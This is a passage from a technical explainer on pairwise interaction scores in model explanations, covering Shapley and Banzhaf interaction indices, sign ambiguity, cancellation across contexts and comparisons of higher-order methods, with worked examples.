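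Two other scores did less well at finding pairs in the neural networks. The paper's own score, which uses only the context in which all other inputs are present, reached 0.86. Friedman's H-statistic, which measures interaction over a whole dataset, ranked only 15% of the true pairs at the top, even after averaging over examples. The paper therefore recommends pairwise indices for finding which inputs interact, and its own labels for describing how they interact.

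Real data has no known logic to compare with, so the paper tested how well TreeSHAP scores (exact Shapley-type scores for tree models) could reproduce the labels from its own method. For 170 inputs that this method had labeled redundant or gated, an input's own score and its interactions gave the same label in 66% of cases. Adding the total score of the other inputs raised this to 96%. These figures measure agreement between two methods rather than correctness, but they suggest that the other inputs' total score also matters outside synthetic examples.

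### Duplicates that the network does not use

Inputs that are redundant in the data may not be redundant in the network, because the network may leave one of them unused, and an unused copy has an index of zero with the original. When one column was nearly a copy of another, the boosted trees in the same paper relied mainly on one of them, and the method labeled the copy inactive in 72% of examples.

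Shamail and McWhite found something similar in a small experiment where the target equaled one input and a second input was the cube of the first plus noise. Correlation and mutual information showed the redundancy, but SHAP interaction values did not. Their own measure, the L-score, is computed by adding inputs in random order and recording how much each reduces the prediction error. It also showed the redundancy, because whichever of the two inputs came second helped little.

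The L-score runs from −1 for synergy to +1 for redundancy, the opposite of the usual reading of the pairwise index, so anyone comparing the two has to reverse the sign of one first. More importantly, they measure different things. A pairwise index near zero shows only that this network does not combine the two columns on average under the chosen masking, and the columns may still carry the same information.

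### Adding inputs or removing them

The sign also depends on whether an analyst measures effects by adding inputs to a masked example or by removing them from a complete one. *Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) defines the interaction of two inputs as the drop in output when both are removed, minus the drops when each is removed separately. In the AND case, removing either input lowers the output by 1 and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR case, removing one input leaves the output unchanged and removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is +1.

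For any four outputs, this formula gives the negative of the pair difference. Oh nevertheless interprets positive values as synergy and negative values as suppression. As written, the definition would label the two AND inputs suppressive and the two OR inputs synergistic. Readers of a paper that uses a signed interaction score should therefore test its formula on AND before interpreting the results.

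*How do features act in an individual prediction?* uses the usual pair difference and corrects several claims from earlier work on the same method. For example, *Beyond feature attribution* reports that smoking by itself has almost no effect in models that predict medical insurance charges. The corrected analysis finds that, for smokers, smoking raises the predicted charge by about $18,800 on average, before any interaction. The later paper attributes the earlier near-zero result to a faulty rule for crediting separate effects.

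The interaction of smoking with all the other columns averages +$7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and −$8,804 for those with a lower index. The negative value means that smoking raises the predicted charge less for the second group, not that smoking and a lower weight "conflict" or that smoking protects anyone.

The corrected paper also withdraws a rule about "suppressor" terms. The sign of an interaction depends on both the coefficient and which side of its baseline each input lies. *Beyond feature attribution* predicts a negative interaction for a function such as 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ because the product has a negative coefficient. But if both inputs average 0.5 and the example has x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the interaction is −5 × 0.4 × (−0.4) = +0.8.

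### A separate score for redundancy

One response to the ambiguity of negative values is to compute a second score. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, study networks that classify films from a poster and a plot summary, among other tasks. They ask whether a piano in the poster and the word "piano" in the plot are redundant or matter only in combination. They note that an index of zero or below does not distinguish redundancy from antagonism, so they add a "redundancy gap" score that uses the same four masked outputs as the index.

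The redundancy score uses two numbers from each context, the joint gain of the two inputs and the larger of their separate gains. The shared support is the smaller of these numbers, or zero if that number is negative, and the gap is the distance between them. The score is the average support divided by 1 plus the average gap. In the OR case, where either input can replace the other, both numbers are 1, so the score is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. Now suppose that j blocks i, so that i raises the output by 1 when j is masked, but the output is 0 whenever j is present. The index is again −1, but the joint gain is 0, so the redundancy score is 0.

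The score gives the wrong answer in two other cases. If each input alone lowers the output by 1 and both together also lower it by 1, the support is zero and so is the score, even though the inputs are fully redundant. If i always adds 1 and j never does anything, the joint gain and the larger separate gain are both 1, so the score is 1, the same as for OR, although j cannot replace i. Kim and colleagues compute the score only for inputs that already look important, which should make inactive partners less common but does not exclude them. Looking at the four outputs directly avoids both errors, because they show that both separate effects are downward in the first case and that j has no separate effect in the second.

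### Discarding the negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) argue in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* that negative interactions make important inputs look unimportant. They propose leaving these interactions out when computing the scores of single inputs.

Their argument starts by rewriting the Shapley value. Consider an order in which several inputs arrive before i. We can build up i's marginal contribution by starting from its effect with everything else masked, then adding the earlier inputs one at a time. Each addition changes i's effect by one pair difference. Averaging over all orders gives

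φ(i) = [effect of i with everything else masked] + Σ w(S) × Δij(S)

The sum runs over every other input j and every context S without i and j. The weight w(S) is 1 divided by n times the number of ways to choose |S| inputs from n − 1. In the three-input game from the earlier sections, it is 1/3 for the empty context and 1/6 for a context of one input. Input a has an effect of 1 by itself, pair differences of 2 and 1 with b, and pair differences of 0 and −1 with c. Its Shapley value is therefore

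1 + 2/3 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/6 = 5/3

as before. This form makes it clear that every negative pair difference lowers the value of both inputs. In game theory, a game without any negative pair differences is called convex, and Chang and colleagues maintain that the Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide the output only in such games.

They illustrate the problem with eight players and this function, where each x is 1 if the player is present and 0 otherwise:

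max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Player 8 can bring in 7 and player 4 only 4, yet player 8's Shapley value is 2.5 and player 4's is 3.25. This is because players 5 to 8 can each supply the first 6 units of the second maximum, so each receives 1.5 for those units, and only player 8 can supply the last unit. Player 4 shares just one unit with its group and keeps the other 3. The pair difference of players 5 and 8 with everyone else absent is 7 − 6 − 7 + 0 = −6.

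A second example uses σ, the S-shaped curve that converts a logit into a probability:

10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄)

Here player 1 alone raises the output by 4.99 and player 3 alone by 3.81, but their Shapley values are 2.51 and 3.73. Once player 2 is present, the first term is already close to its maximum of 10, so player 1 can add almost nothing. The pair difference is about −5 for players 1 and 2 and −0.15 for players 3 and 4.

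From such examples, Chang and colleagues conclude that negative interactions in networks come from redundancy or from saturation, where the output cannot rise much further. They consider conflict unlikely because a network uses all its inputs to reach a decision. They also identify components that would produce these effects, such as max pooling in image networks, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

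The proposed remedy, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces every negative pair difference in the formula with zero. In the first example, player 8 then gets 7 and player 4 gets 4. In the second, player 1 gets 4.99 and player 3 gets 3.81. If a game has no negative pair differences, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

Whether the original ranking of players 8 and 4 is a defect depends on what the ranking is for. With everyone present, removing player 8 lowers the output by 1 and removing player 4 lowers it by 3, so the Shapley values are in the right order for deciding which player to do without. The new scores measure what a player can achieve if no other player has already supplied it.

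The remedy gives up efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the full output, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. In the first example, all the pair differences are zero or negative, so each player's score is what it can produce alone. The eight scores are 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 7, which add up to 32, while the full output is 11. The scores can still be used to rank the players.

More seriously, not every negative interaction comes from redundancy or saturation. For "not good", the ordinary Shapley values are 0.25 for "good" and −2.25 for "not", which add up to the phrase's score of −2. Discarding the interaction of −3.5 leaves 2 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", which add up to +1.5, so the explanation is positive overall for a phrase that the network scores as negative.

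The remedy also treats the same redundancy differently depending on which class the analyst records. In the OR case, it drops the negative interaction and gives each input a score of 1. Multiplying the output by −1 makes the interaction positive, so the remedy keeps it and gives each input −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The ordinary Shapley value of each input would be 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, differing only in sign, as one would expect.

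Chang and colleagues warn that removing all negative interactions could misrepresent some inputs when a lower output has a meaning of its own, as in regression, where the network predicts a quantity such as a price. For these cases they suggest treating negative values differently, for example by shrinking them instead of removing them.

Their experiments support the remedy for one purpose, finding the parts of an image that are enough for the network's decision. They divided images into 400 patches and restored patches in order of their scores until the network's class probabilities closely matched those for the full image. On average this took 203 patches with the new scores and 282 with sampled Shapley values. In a film review, the sampled Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while the new scores highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". These results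 are consistent with a lot of redundancy between neighbouring patches and words. But the experiments did not check individual pairs, so they cannot show that a particular negative value comes from redundancy.

### Labeling a pair from its four outputs

The four outputs that make up a pair difference contain the information missing from its sign, so an analyst only has to store them separately instead of storing their combination. The following procedure takes the rules of *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, which apply to one input and all the others, and adapts them to a single pair. It labels i, and the analyst then repeats it with i and j exchanged to label j.

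1. Compute the separate effects. A = v(S with i) − v(S) is the effect of i while j is masked, and C = v(S with j) − v(S) is the effect of j while i is masked.
2. Compute the joint effect, J = v(S with i and j) − v(S). The effect of i when j is present is B = J − C, and the pair difference is B − A.
3. Choose the smallest effect that matters for the question. If A and B are both smaller than this in size, i is inactive. If they differ by less than this, i acts independently of j.
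4. If A and B are both large enough to matter and have opposite signs, the label is reversal.
5. Otherwise, if B is larger in size than A, the label is amplification.
6. Otherwise j weakens the effect of i. If C has the same direction as A and is at least half as large as the effect that i loses, the label is redundancy. If not, it is gating.

Applied to the cases above, the procedure gives these labels:

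| Input, with its partner | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either input of AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | amplification |
| Either input of OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | redundancy |
| "dull" with "boring" | −1 | 0 | −1 | redundancy |
| "good" with "not" | 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | reversal |
| "not" with "good" | −0.5 | −4 | 2 | amplification |
| High income with low savings, both required | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | gating |
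| Low savings with high income, both required | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | amplification |

The last two rows describe the same interaction in two ways. Low savings cancel the benefit of a high income, and they hurt an applicant more when that applicant's income would otherwise have helped. Whenever j gates i, the effect of j in the presence of i has the opposite sign to the effect of i alone. Gating therefore cannot occur in a game where adding an input never lowers the output, and the usual reading works there.

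With more than two inputs, the analyst can average each of the four outputs over contexts, using the weights of the index. A then becomes the Shapley value of i with j always masked, B its Shapley value with j always present, and C the Shapley value of j with i always masked. For inputs a and c in the three-input game, A = 2, B = 1.5 and C = 0.5. The index is −0.5, and the label for a is redundancy, because the 0.5 drop in a's value when c is present equals c's value when a is masked. This label describes the average, and the relationship can differ in individual contexts.

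The labels depend heavily on the threshold in step 3. In the same paper's tests, labels for the trained neural networks agreed with those for the true functions in 95% of cases when the threshold was a tenth of the standard deviation of the output. With a threshold of a hundredth, agreement fell to 60%, because small irregularities in the trained models looked like real interactions. Labeling each background row separately and taking the most common label gave 42% agreement, so it is better to average the effects first. Repeating the labeling on resampled background rows shows how stable a label is. The cutoff of one half in step 6 is a convention, so an analyst should report C itself when it is close to one half.

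The label "redundancy" still covers both of the causes that Chang and colleagues name. In the earlier example, two inputs each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. The procedure labels them redundant on the probability scale because each adds 0.38 alone and only 0.10 after the other. They are independent on the log-odds scale, so the apparent redundancy comes from saturation. If the output is exactly unchanged by the second input once the first is present, as in the OR case, it is unchanged on every scale. Recomputing the four outputs as log-odds therefore removes saturation due to the probability curve and keeps the redundancy of inputs that replace each other.

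## Contexts that cancel each other

The index is an average over contexts, so it can be near zero even when two inputs interact strongly in many contexts, because positive and negative interactions cancel. An index near zero therefore doesn't show that the inputs act independently.

Suppose a spam filter checks for five suspicious phrases and outputs 1 if at least three of them are present, and 0 otherwise. Take any two of the phrases, i and j. With one other phrase present, the output is 1 only if both i and j are present, so the pair works like AND and the pair difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. With two others present, either i or j is enough, so the pair works like OR and the pair difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With none or all three of the others present, the pair difference is 0. The index averages 0, 1, −1 and 0 over the four context sizes, which gives 0.

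The general version is the threshold game, where v(S) = 1 if at least k of the n inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The pair difference is +1 in every context of size k − 2, −1 in every context of size k − 1, and 0 in all others. Each context size has a total weight of 1/(n − 1), so

I(i,j) = (1 − 1)/(n − 1) = 0

for every k from 2 to n − 1. Only pure OR (k = 1) and pure AND (k = n) escape the cancellation, because one of the two context sizes doesn't exist. Their indices are −1/(n − 1) and 1/(n − 1).

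The sum check from the definition of the index gives the same result. For these values of k, an input contributes 0 both when all other inputs are present and when they are all masked. Since all pairs are alike, every index must be 0.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the index using the majority function, a threshold game with k = n/2, rounded up. They find the zeros unexpected because a majority vote is intuitively all about interaction. With three inputs, each pair's index is its own Möbius term of 1 plus half of the triple's term of −2, which gives zero. This zero is a correct average, but it is a mistake to read it as independence.

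Smoother networks can produce the same result. Suppose five inputs each add 2 to a logit that starts at −5. On the probability scale, the pair difference for any two of them is +0.18, +0.24, −0.24 and −0.18 when zero, one, two and three of the others are present. The index is 0, even though the pair difference is at least 0.18 in size in every context. On the log-odds scale the index is also 0, but because the pair difference is 0 in every context, the inputs do act independently. Both indices were calculated exactly, so neither zero is due to sampling error.

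### Weighting every context equally

The Banzhaf interaction index averages the same pair differences but gives every context the same weight:

B(i,j) = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × Σ Δij(S), over all contexts S without i and j

In the threshold game, write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The pair difference is +1 in C(n−2, k−2) contexts and −1 in C(n−2, k−1) contexts. With five inputs, each pair has eight contexts:

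| k | Contexts with +1 | Contexts with −1 | Shapley interaction index | Banzhaf interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 5 (AND) | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.125 |

For k of 2 or more, the number of contexts with −1 is (n − k)/(k − 1) times the number with +1. Subtracting gives

B(i,j) = [C(n−2, k−2) / 2ⁿ⁻²] × [2k − (n + 1)] / (k − 1)

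The index therefore has the same sign as 2k − (n + 1). *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives 2k − (n + 3) instead. For n = 5 and k = 4 that expression is 0, but the table shows three contexts with +1 and only one with −1. That expression would be correct if the threshold were k − 1, so it may contain an off-by-one error.

The difference matters because Patel and colleagues use this game to show that the Banzhaf index detects interactions that the Shapley index misses. It does so for most thresholds, but for a simple majority of an odd number of inputs, where k = (n + 1)/2, the Banzhaf index is also 0. Their expression gives a negative value in that case.

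### What speaks for each weighting

Patel and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The Shapley interaction index also satisfies three of them, so those three give no reason to choose one weighting over the other. They are symmetry, a condition that fixes the interaction of all n inputs together, and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires a pair's index to be higher in one model than in another if the pair difference in the first model is at least as high in every context and higher in at least one.

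The choice rests on the fourth axiom, which applies when an analyst merges i and j into one input. The merged input's index with any third input must equal the sum of the indices that i and j had with it. Patel and colleagues give the example of two parsers, one that keeps "isn't" whole and one that splits it into "is" and "n't". A reader would want the scores of the two pieces to add up to the score of the whole word.

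The threshold game with n = 5 and k = 4 shows how the Shapley index can break this rule. Suppose i and j are two halves of a word, and c is another input. Each half has a Shapley interaction index of 0 with c. After merging, the word counts as two inputs towards the threshold, and its pair difference with c is 1 when one other input is present and 0 when none or two are. Its Shapley index with c is therefore 1/3, although the halves' indices sum to 0. The merged word's Banzhaf index is 0.5, which equals the sum of the halves' indices of 0.25 each. Patel and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a random forest that predicts income. After they merged two columns that held the same information about education, the merged column's Shapley indices with marital status and capital gain tended to exceed the sums of the separate columns' indices.

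The rule applies only to pairs that include the merged input. Merging b and c in the earlier example changed the Shapley index of i and j from −1/3 to +1, and it changes their Banzhaf index more, from −1 to +1. An analyst who uses equal weighting therefore still has to choose sensible units.

Least-squares fitting can justify either the Banzhaf or the Shapley interaction index, depending on how the masked inputs are weighted. Ordinary least squares weights all 2ⁿ masked inputs equally. When it is used to fit a quadratic function of the inputs' presence to the outputs, the coefficient of the product of i and j is their Banzhaf interaction index, as Patel and colleagues derive from a 1992 theorem by Hammer and Holzman. KernelSHAP-IQ obtains the Shapley interaction index from a fit with different weights. The choice between the indices then depends on which masked inputs the fit should match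 best.

For large inputs, the main argument for the Shapley weighting is that it gives meaningful weight to contexts close to the actual example. With 196 image patches, the context in which every other patch is present has a weight of 1/195 in the Shapley index and 1/2¹⁹⁴ in the Banzhaf index. An interaction that appears only in a nearly complete image therefore has almost no effect on the Banzhaf index. Similarly, a Möbius term m(T) is divided by |T| − 1 in the Shapley index and by 2 to the power |T| − 2 in the Banzhaf index, so the divisors for a term with eleven inputs are 10 and 512.

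The Shapley interaction index also fits the scores that most analysts already report, because it is a difference between two Shapley values. The Banzhaf index is the same kind of difference between two Banzhaf values. Analysts who mainly need pair scores to stay stable when the tokenizer changes have a good reason to prefer the Banzhaf index. Neither index prevents cancellation, because any fixed set of positive weights gives zero for some strongly interacting pairs.

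### Splitting the index by context size

Instead of settling on one set of weights, an analyst can look at each context size separately. Zhang and colleagues define a component for each size s:

I_s(i,j) = the average of Δij(S) over all contexts S of size s

The pairwise index is the plain average of these components:

I(i,j) = [1/(n − 1)] × Σ I_s(i,j), with s running from 0 to n − 2

The Banzhaf index is a weighted average of the same components, with weight C(n−2, s)/2ⁿ⁻² on size s, so we can compute both indices from one set of components and see where they differ. For the spam filter, the components are 0, 1, −1 and 0, which shows the change from AND to OR.

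Zhang and colleagues also prove that averaging I_s(i,j) over all partners j gives the change in i's average marginal contribution when the context grows from s inputs to s + 1, which makes a useful check. In the earlier three-input game, a contributes 1 alone, 2 on average with one other input present, and 2 with both. Its interaction components at context size 0 are 2 with b and 0 with c, which average to 1, matching the rise from 1 to 2. At size 1 they are 1 and −1, which average to 0, matching the lack of change from one other input to two.

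Contexts of the same size can still cancel within a component. Suppose the output is 1 when i, j and b are present without c, −1 when i, j and c are present without b, and 0 otherwise. The pair difference of i and j is +1 when the context contains only b, −1 when it contains only c, and 0 in the other two contexts, so all three components are 0.

Each component mixes the Möbius terms of small and large sets, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a component at a large context size therefore may not reflect the joint effect of many inputs. For example, if the only Möbius term containing both i and j is m(ij), the pair difference is m(ij) in every context, so the component is the same at every size.

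### Where trained networks show pair effects

Deng and colleagues (2025) measured these components in a wide range of trained networks. They call the context size the "order" of an interaction.

| Type of network | Architectures | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image networks | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18/20/50/56, GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
| Vision transformers | ViT, DeiT, PVT, TNT, Swin | Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet |
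| Networks for 3D point clouds | DGCNN, GCNN, PointConv, PointNet, PointNet++ | ModelNet10, ShapeNet |
| Language transformers | BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet, ALBERT | SST-2, AG News, CoLA |
| Fully connected networks for tables | 5 and 8 layers | Census income, TV commercials |

To measure strength at a given context size, they computed the component for each pair in each example, took its absolute value, and averaged over pairs and examples. They then divided this average by its mean over all context sizes, so a strength of 1 is average for that network. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe the details for images in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, an earlier version of the study. They divided each image into 16 × 16 patches, replaced masked patches with the average pixel value, and recorded the log-odds of the true class. They used 50 correctly classified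 images per dataset, and sampled pairs and contexts because there were too many to enumerate.

In all these networks, the curves were roughly U-shaped. Interaction strength was high when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the inputs were in the context, and low when about half were. The pattern appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and persisted to the end of training. Deng and colleagues call it the "interaction bottleneck".

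This measure doesn't capture sign. A pair with components of +0.4 in small contexts and +0.4 in large ones has the same strength at both ends as a pair with +0.4 and −0.4, even though the components reinforce each other in the first pair's index and cancel in the second's. An analyst therefore can't infer from the U-shape how often indices near zero come from cancellation.

Averaging over contexts before taking the absolute value also affects the result, because effects of opposite sign cancel. With twelve inputs, each pair has one context of size 0, 252 of size 5 and one of size 10. If the pair difference were +1 or −1 at random in every context, the average strength would be 1 at both ends and about 0.05 in the middle. The curve of strength against context size would be a deep U, even though each pair interacts equally strongly in every context. A low value in the middle may therefore mean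 that the effects there are small, or that they differ in sign and cancel.

The explanation that Deng and colleagues propose also relies on cancellation, but during training. They write the output as a sum of single-input effects and components I_s(i,j), and split each training update into the parts that act on each component. A component averages over C(n−2, s) contexts, which is by far the largest number when s is about half of n. If the gradients from different contexts are independent and average to zero, they mostly cancel in the middle. The strength of learning at size s is then proportional to

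(n − s − 1) / √C(n−2, s)

With n = 12 inputs and the value at context size 0 scaled to 1, the formula gives 0.03 at size 5 and 0.09 at size 10. It therefore predicts a lopsided U-shaped curve, whose right side gets lower as n grows. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n with a smaller number, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly. Because they can choose this number, a good match is weaker evidence for the formula.

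Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, had already disputed this explanation as the 2021 version presented it. They argue that the formula implies networks with a hundred or more inputs can learn only in the smallest contexts, yet networks do well on tasks that need larger ones, such as predicting how proteins fit together. They also reject the assumption about gradients, which should depend on the context size, the data and the architecture.

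Their most damaging evidence is that ResNets with random weights, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, already had stronger pair effects in small and large contexts than in medium-sized ones. Training changed this pattern little, and difficulty of learning can't explain something that exists before any learning. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the small filters of convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first.

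They also found networks without the pattern. On two datasets of small molecules, a graph network called EGNN had its strongest effects in small contexts before training, but after training they were strongest when roughly 50% to 80% of the atoms were present. This is chemically plausible because groups of atoms often determine a molecule's properties. Their method differs somewhat, because they delete atoms instead of replacing them and count the pair itself as part of the context. Even so, the U-shape seems to be common in image and language networks but not universal.

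This pattern matters when choosing an index. When there are many inputs, the Banzhaf index depends mostly on contexts containing about half of them, where the average effects in these networks are weak. The Shapley index also includes the strong effects in contexts containing very few or nearly all of the inputs.

### Training networks to shift the pattern

Deng and colleagues also trained networks to use or avoid pair effects at particular context sizes. They take a random set of inputs, S₁, and a larger set, S₂, that contains it, and compute v(S₂) − (|S₂|/|S₁|) × v(S₁) for each class. This cancels the effects of single inputs and leaves a weighted sum of pair effects. The weights peak at context sizes near |S₁| and fall to zero near |S₂|. One added loss is lower when the network classifies correctly from this quantity alone, and another is lower when the network cannot classify from it.

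Both losses changed the curves as intended, so the researchers could compare ordinary networks with networks whose pair effects they had suppressed in large contexts, boosted in medium contexts, or suppressed in small contexts. The table gives three of their results.

| Network | Training loss, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Gap between training and test loss, same network | Accuracy under attack, 8-layer network on census data |
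|---|---|---|---|
| Large contexts suppressed | 0.059 | 0.396 | 44.65% |
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.507 | 39.33% |
| Medium contexts boosted | – | – | 18.10% |
| Small contexts suppressed | 0.002 | 0.614 | 2.02% |

The attack makes small changes to the inputs to cause errors. Networks without strong effects in large contexts resisted it best and had the smallest gap between training and test loss, but they fitted the training data less closely. Networks without strong effects in small contexts were the most fragile. They also depended more on the overall layout of an image, since they did much better when the researchers masked only its borders rather than random patches.

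Deng and colleagues conclude that effects in large contexts improve a network's fit to its training data, but their results only partly support this. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks in which effects in small contexts were suppressed had a slightly higher training loss than ordinary ones (0.011 against 0.006 for VGG-16). The extra loss terms also expose the modified networks to masked inputs during training, so the fairest comparison is between two modified networks. That comparison still shows a large difference in robustness.

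Test accuracy changed much less. In the 2021 version, all four VGG-16 variants scored between 89.99% and 90.84% on CIFAR-10. Networks can therefore classify about equally well with very different curves, and a pair's index may differ between two models with the same accuracy.

### What to report beside the average

An analyst who samples contexts already has the pair differences needed to detect cancellation. Three numbers, reported with the index, are enough to distinguish the cases above: the standard deviation of the pair difference across contexts, the share of contexts with each sign, and the pair difference in the full context, where all the other inputs are present. The first two should use the same context weights as the index. In the table, each example has five inputs and an index of 0 for every pair.

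| Example | Standard deviation | Positive contexts | Negative contexts | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs add to the logit, output in log-odds | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Same network, output as a probability | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Threshold game, k = 3 | 0.71 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Threshold game, k = 4 | 0.71 | 25% | 25% | −1 |

The full-context value takes only four runs with a fixed baseline, and it measures what users are most likely to want to know, the effect of deleting these two inputs from the actual example. With k = 4, the filter still outputs 1 if only one phrase is deleted but outputs 0 if both are, which the index of 0 doesn't show.

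Patel and colleagues give an example from a decision tree that predicts high income. For one married person with a capital gain, the prediction is 1.00. Masking the capital gain lowers it to 0.67, and masking marital status lowers it to 0.15, whether or not the capital gain is also masked. The full-context value is 1.00 − 0.67 − 0.15 + 0.15 = +0.33, so for this person the capital gain matters only in combination with being married.

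Very small pair differences should count as neither positive nor negative, or numerical noise will inflate both shares. If the replacements come from background rows, the analyst should average over many rows within each context before computing the spread and the shares. Otherwise, differences between rows will look like differences between contexts.

When both signs have a substantial share, the analyst can look for the input that changes the sign by recomputing the pair's index twice for every other input, once with that input always present and once with it always masked. In the example where b and c had opposite effects, the index of i and j is +1/2 with b always present and −1/2 with b always masked.

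## Effects of three or more inputs, and the choice among indices

If a third input changes the pair difference of i and j, the output depends on some combination of at least three inputs. The pairwise index includes part of the effect of every such combination, because each Möbius term m(T) is divided by |T| − 1 and added to the index of every pair inside T.

### Three-way exclusive-or

Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of three binary inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1 and 0 otherwise. The analyst replaces each masked input with 0 or 1 at random and averages the output. Masking any input makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v(S) = 1/2 for every set except the full one.

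For the example (1,1,1), the full output is 1. The pair difference of the first two inputs is then:

- 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 with the third masked
- 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 with the third present

The index is the average, 1/4, and the other two pairs have the same index. Yet no pair has an effect of its own, because no two inputs can move the output from 1/2 without the third. The only joint effect is m(123) = 1/2, and each pair's index is half of it.

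If the third input changes from 1 to 0, the full output becomes 0, m(123) becomes −1/2, and all three indices become −1/4. The first two inputs have the same values in both examples, but their score changes sign.

Reporting the Shapley values as well, which are 1/6 each for (1,1,1), does not resolve the ambiguity. A second game has the same Shapley values, the same pairwise indices of 1/4 and the same full output of 1, but its pairs have effects of their own. In that game, each input alone lowers the output by 1/12, each pair adds a further 1/4, and there is no three-input effect.

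### How the main alternatives divide a larger effect

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that interaction methods differ in how they distribute joint effects among the terms they report, and concludes that the choice of method should depend on the analyst's goal and context. Five alternatives to the pairwise index are in common use. The terms of each sum to the output with all inputs present minus the output with all inputs masked.

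**SHAP interaction values** keep the pairwise index and adjust the single-input scores. The "main effect" of input i is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pairwise indices. In the earlier game of a, b and c, the main effects are 7/6, 7/6 and 1/6, which add up to 2.5. The three pairwise indices add 1.5, for a total of 4. Software usually returns these values as a matrix that splits each pair's index equally between two cells, so the index is twice the value in either cell.

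**k-SII** extends this correction to groups of up to k inputs, and with k = 2 it gives the SHAP interaction values. With k = 3, it subtracts half of each triple's interaction index from the index of each pair inside the triple, and corrects the single inputs again. The highest-order terms always equal the original Shapley interaction indices, as Fumagalli and colleagues point out, and only the lower-order terms change as k grows.

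**Shapley–Taylor**, the index that Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, gives each group below the highest order only its own Möbius term, which is its effect with everything else masked. Each larger group's effect is split equally among the highest-order groups it contains. When pairs are the highest order, a pair's score is the pair difference in the context of the inputs that precede both i and j, averaged over random orderings of all inputs.

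**Faith-Shap** chooses the terms so that the sum of those inside S is as close as possible to v(S), in a weighted least-squares sense. The sum must equal v(S) exactly when all inputs are masked and when all are present. For the exclusive-or example, let each single term be a and each pair term p. Matching v at the full set requires 3a + 3p = 1/2, so p = 1/6 − a. The error is then a with one input present and 2a + p = a + 1/6 with two. The sum of their squares is smallest at a = −1/12, which gives p = 1/4.

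**Integrated Hessians**, from Janizek and colleagues, uses slopes instead of masked runs. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which scores an input by multiplying its distance from its baseline by the output's average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the example. Integrated Hessians applies the same calculation to that score to find how much input j contributes to the score of input i. The results form a matrix with main effects on the diagonal. The method can be applied to exclusive-or by writing 0 and 1 as z = 1 and z = −1, having the network compute (1 − z₁z₂z₃)/2, and setting the baselines to z = 0. Each of the nine cells is then 1/18, so each pair's two cells sum to 1/9.

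The table compares the results for the example (1,1,1), where the output rises by 1/2.

| Method | Highest order | Each single input | Each pair | Triple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and pairwise indices | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | – | 5/4 |
| SHAP interaction values (k-SII with k = 2) | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | – | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | – | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | – | 1/2 |
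| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 1/18 | 1/9 | – | 1/2 |
| k-SII, Faith-Shap or Shapley–Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When pairs are the highest order allowed, every method gives the pairs a nonzero score. For the three methods based on masked inputs, those scores become zero once a triple term is allowed.

The main effect of −1/12 in two of the rows only offsets pair scores whose total is too large. It does not mean that an input lowers the output, which never happens in this game.

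### Choosing between them

The methods differ more for larger groups. The next table shows what share of a joint effect of t inputs each pair in the group receives when pairs are the highest order of interaction. For Integrated Hessians, the effect is a simple product of the t inputs, with baselines of zero.

| Method | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 11 | Any t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise index, SHAP interaction values | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/(t − 1) |
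| Faith-Shap | 1 | 1/2 | 1/22 | 6/(t(t + 1)) |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 1/3 | 1/55 | 2/(t(t − 1)) |
| Integrated Hessians, both cells | 1/2 | 2/9 | 2/121 | 2/t² |

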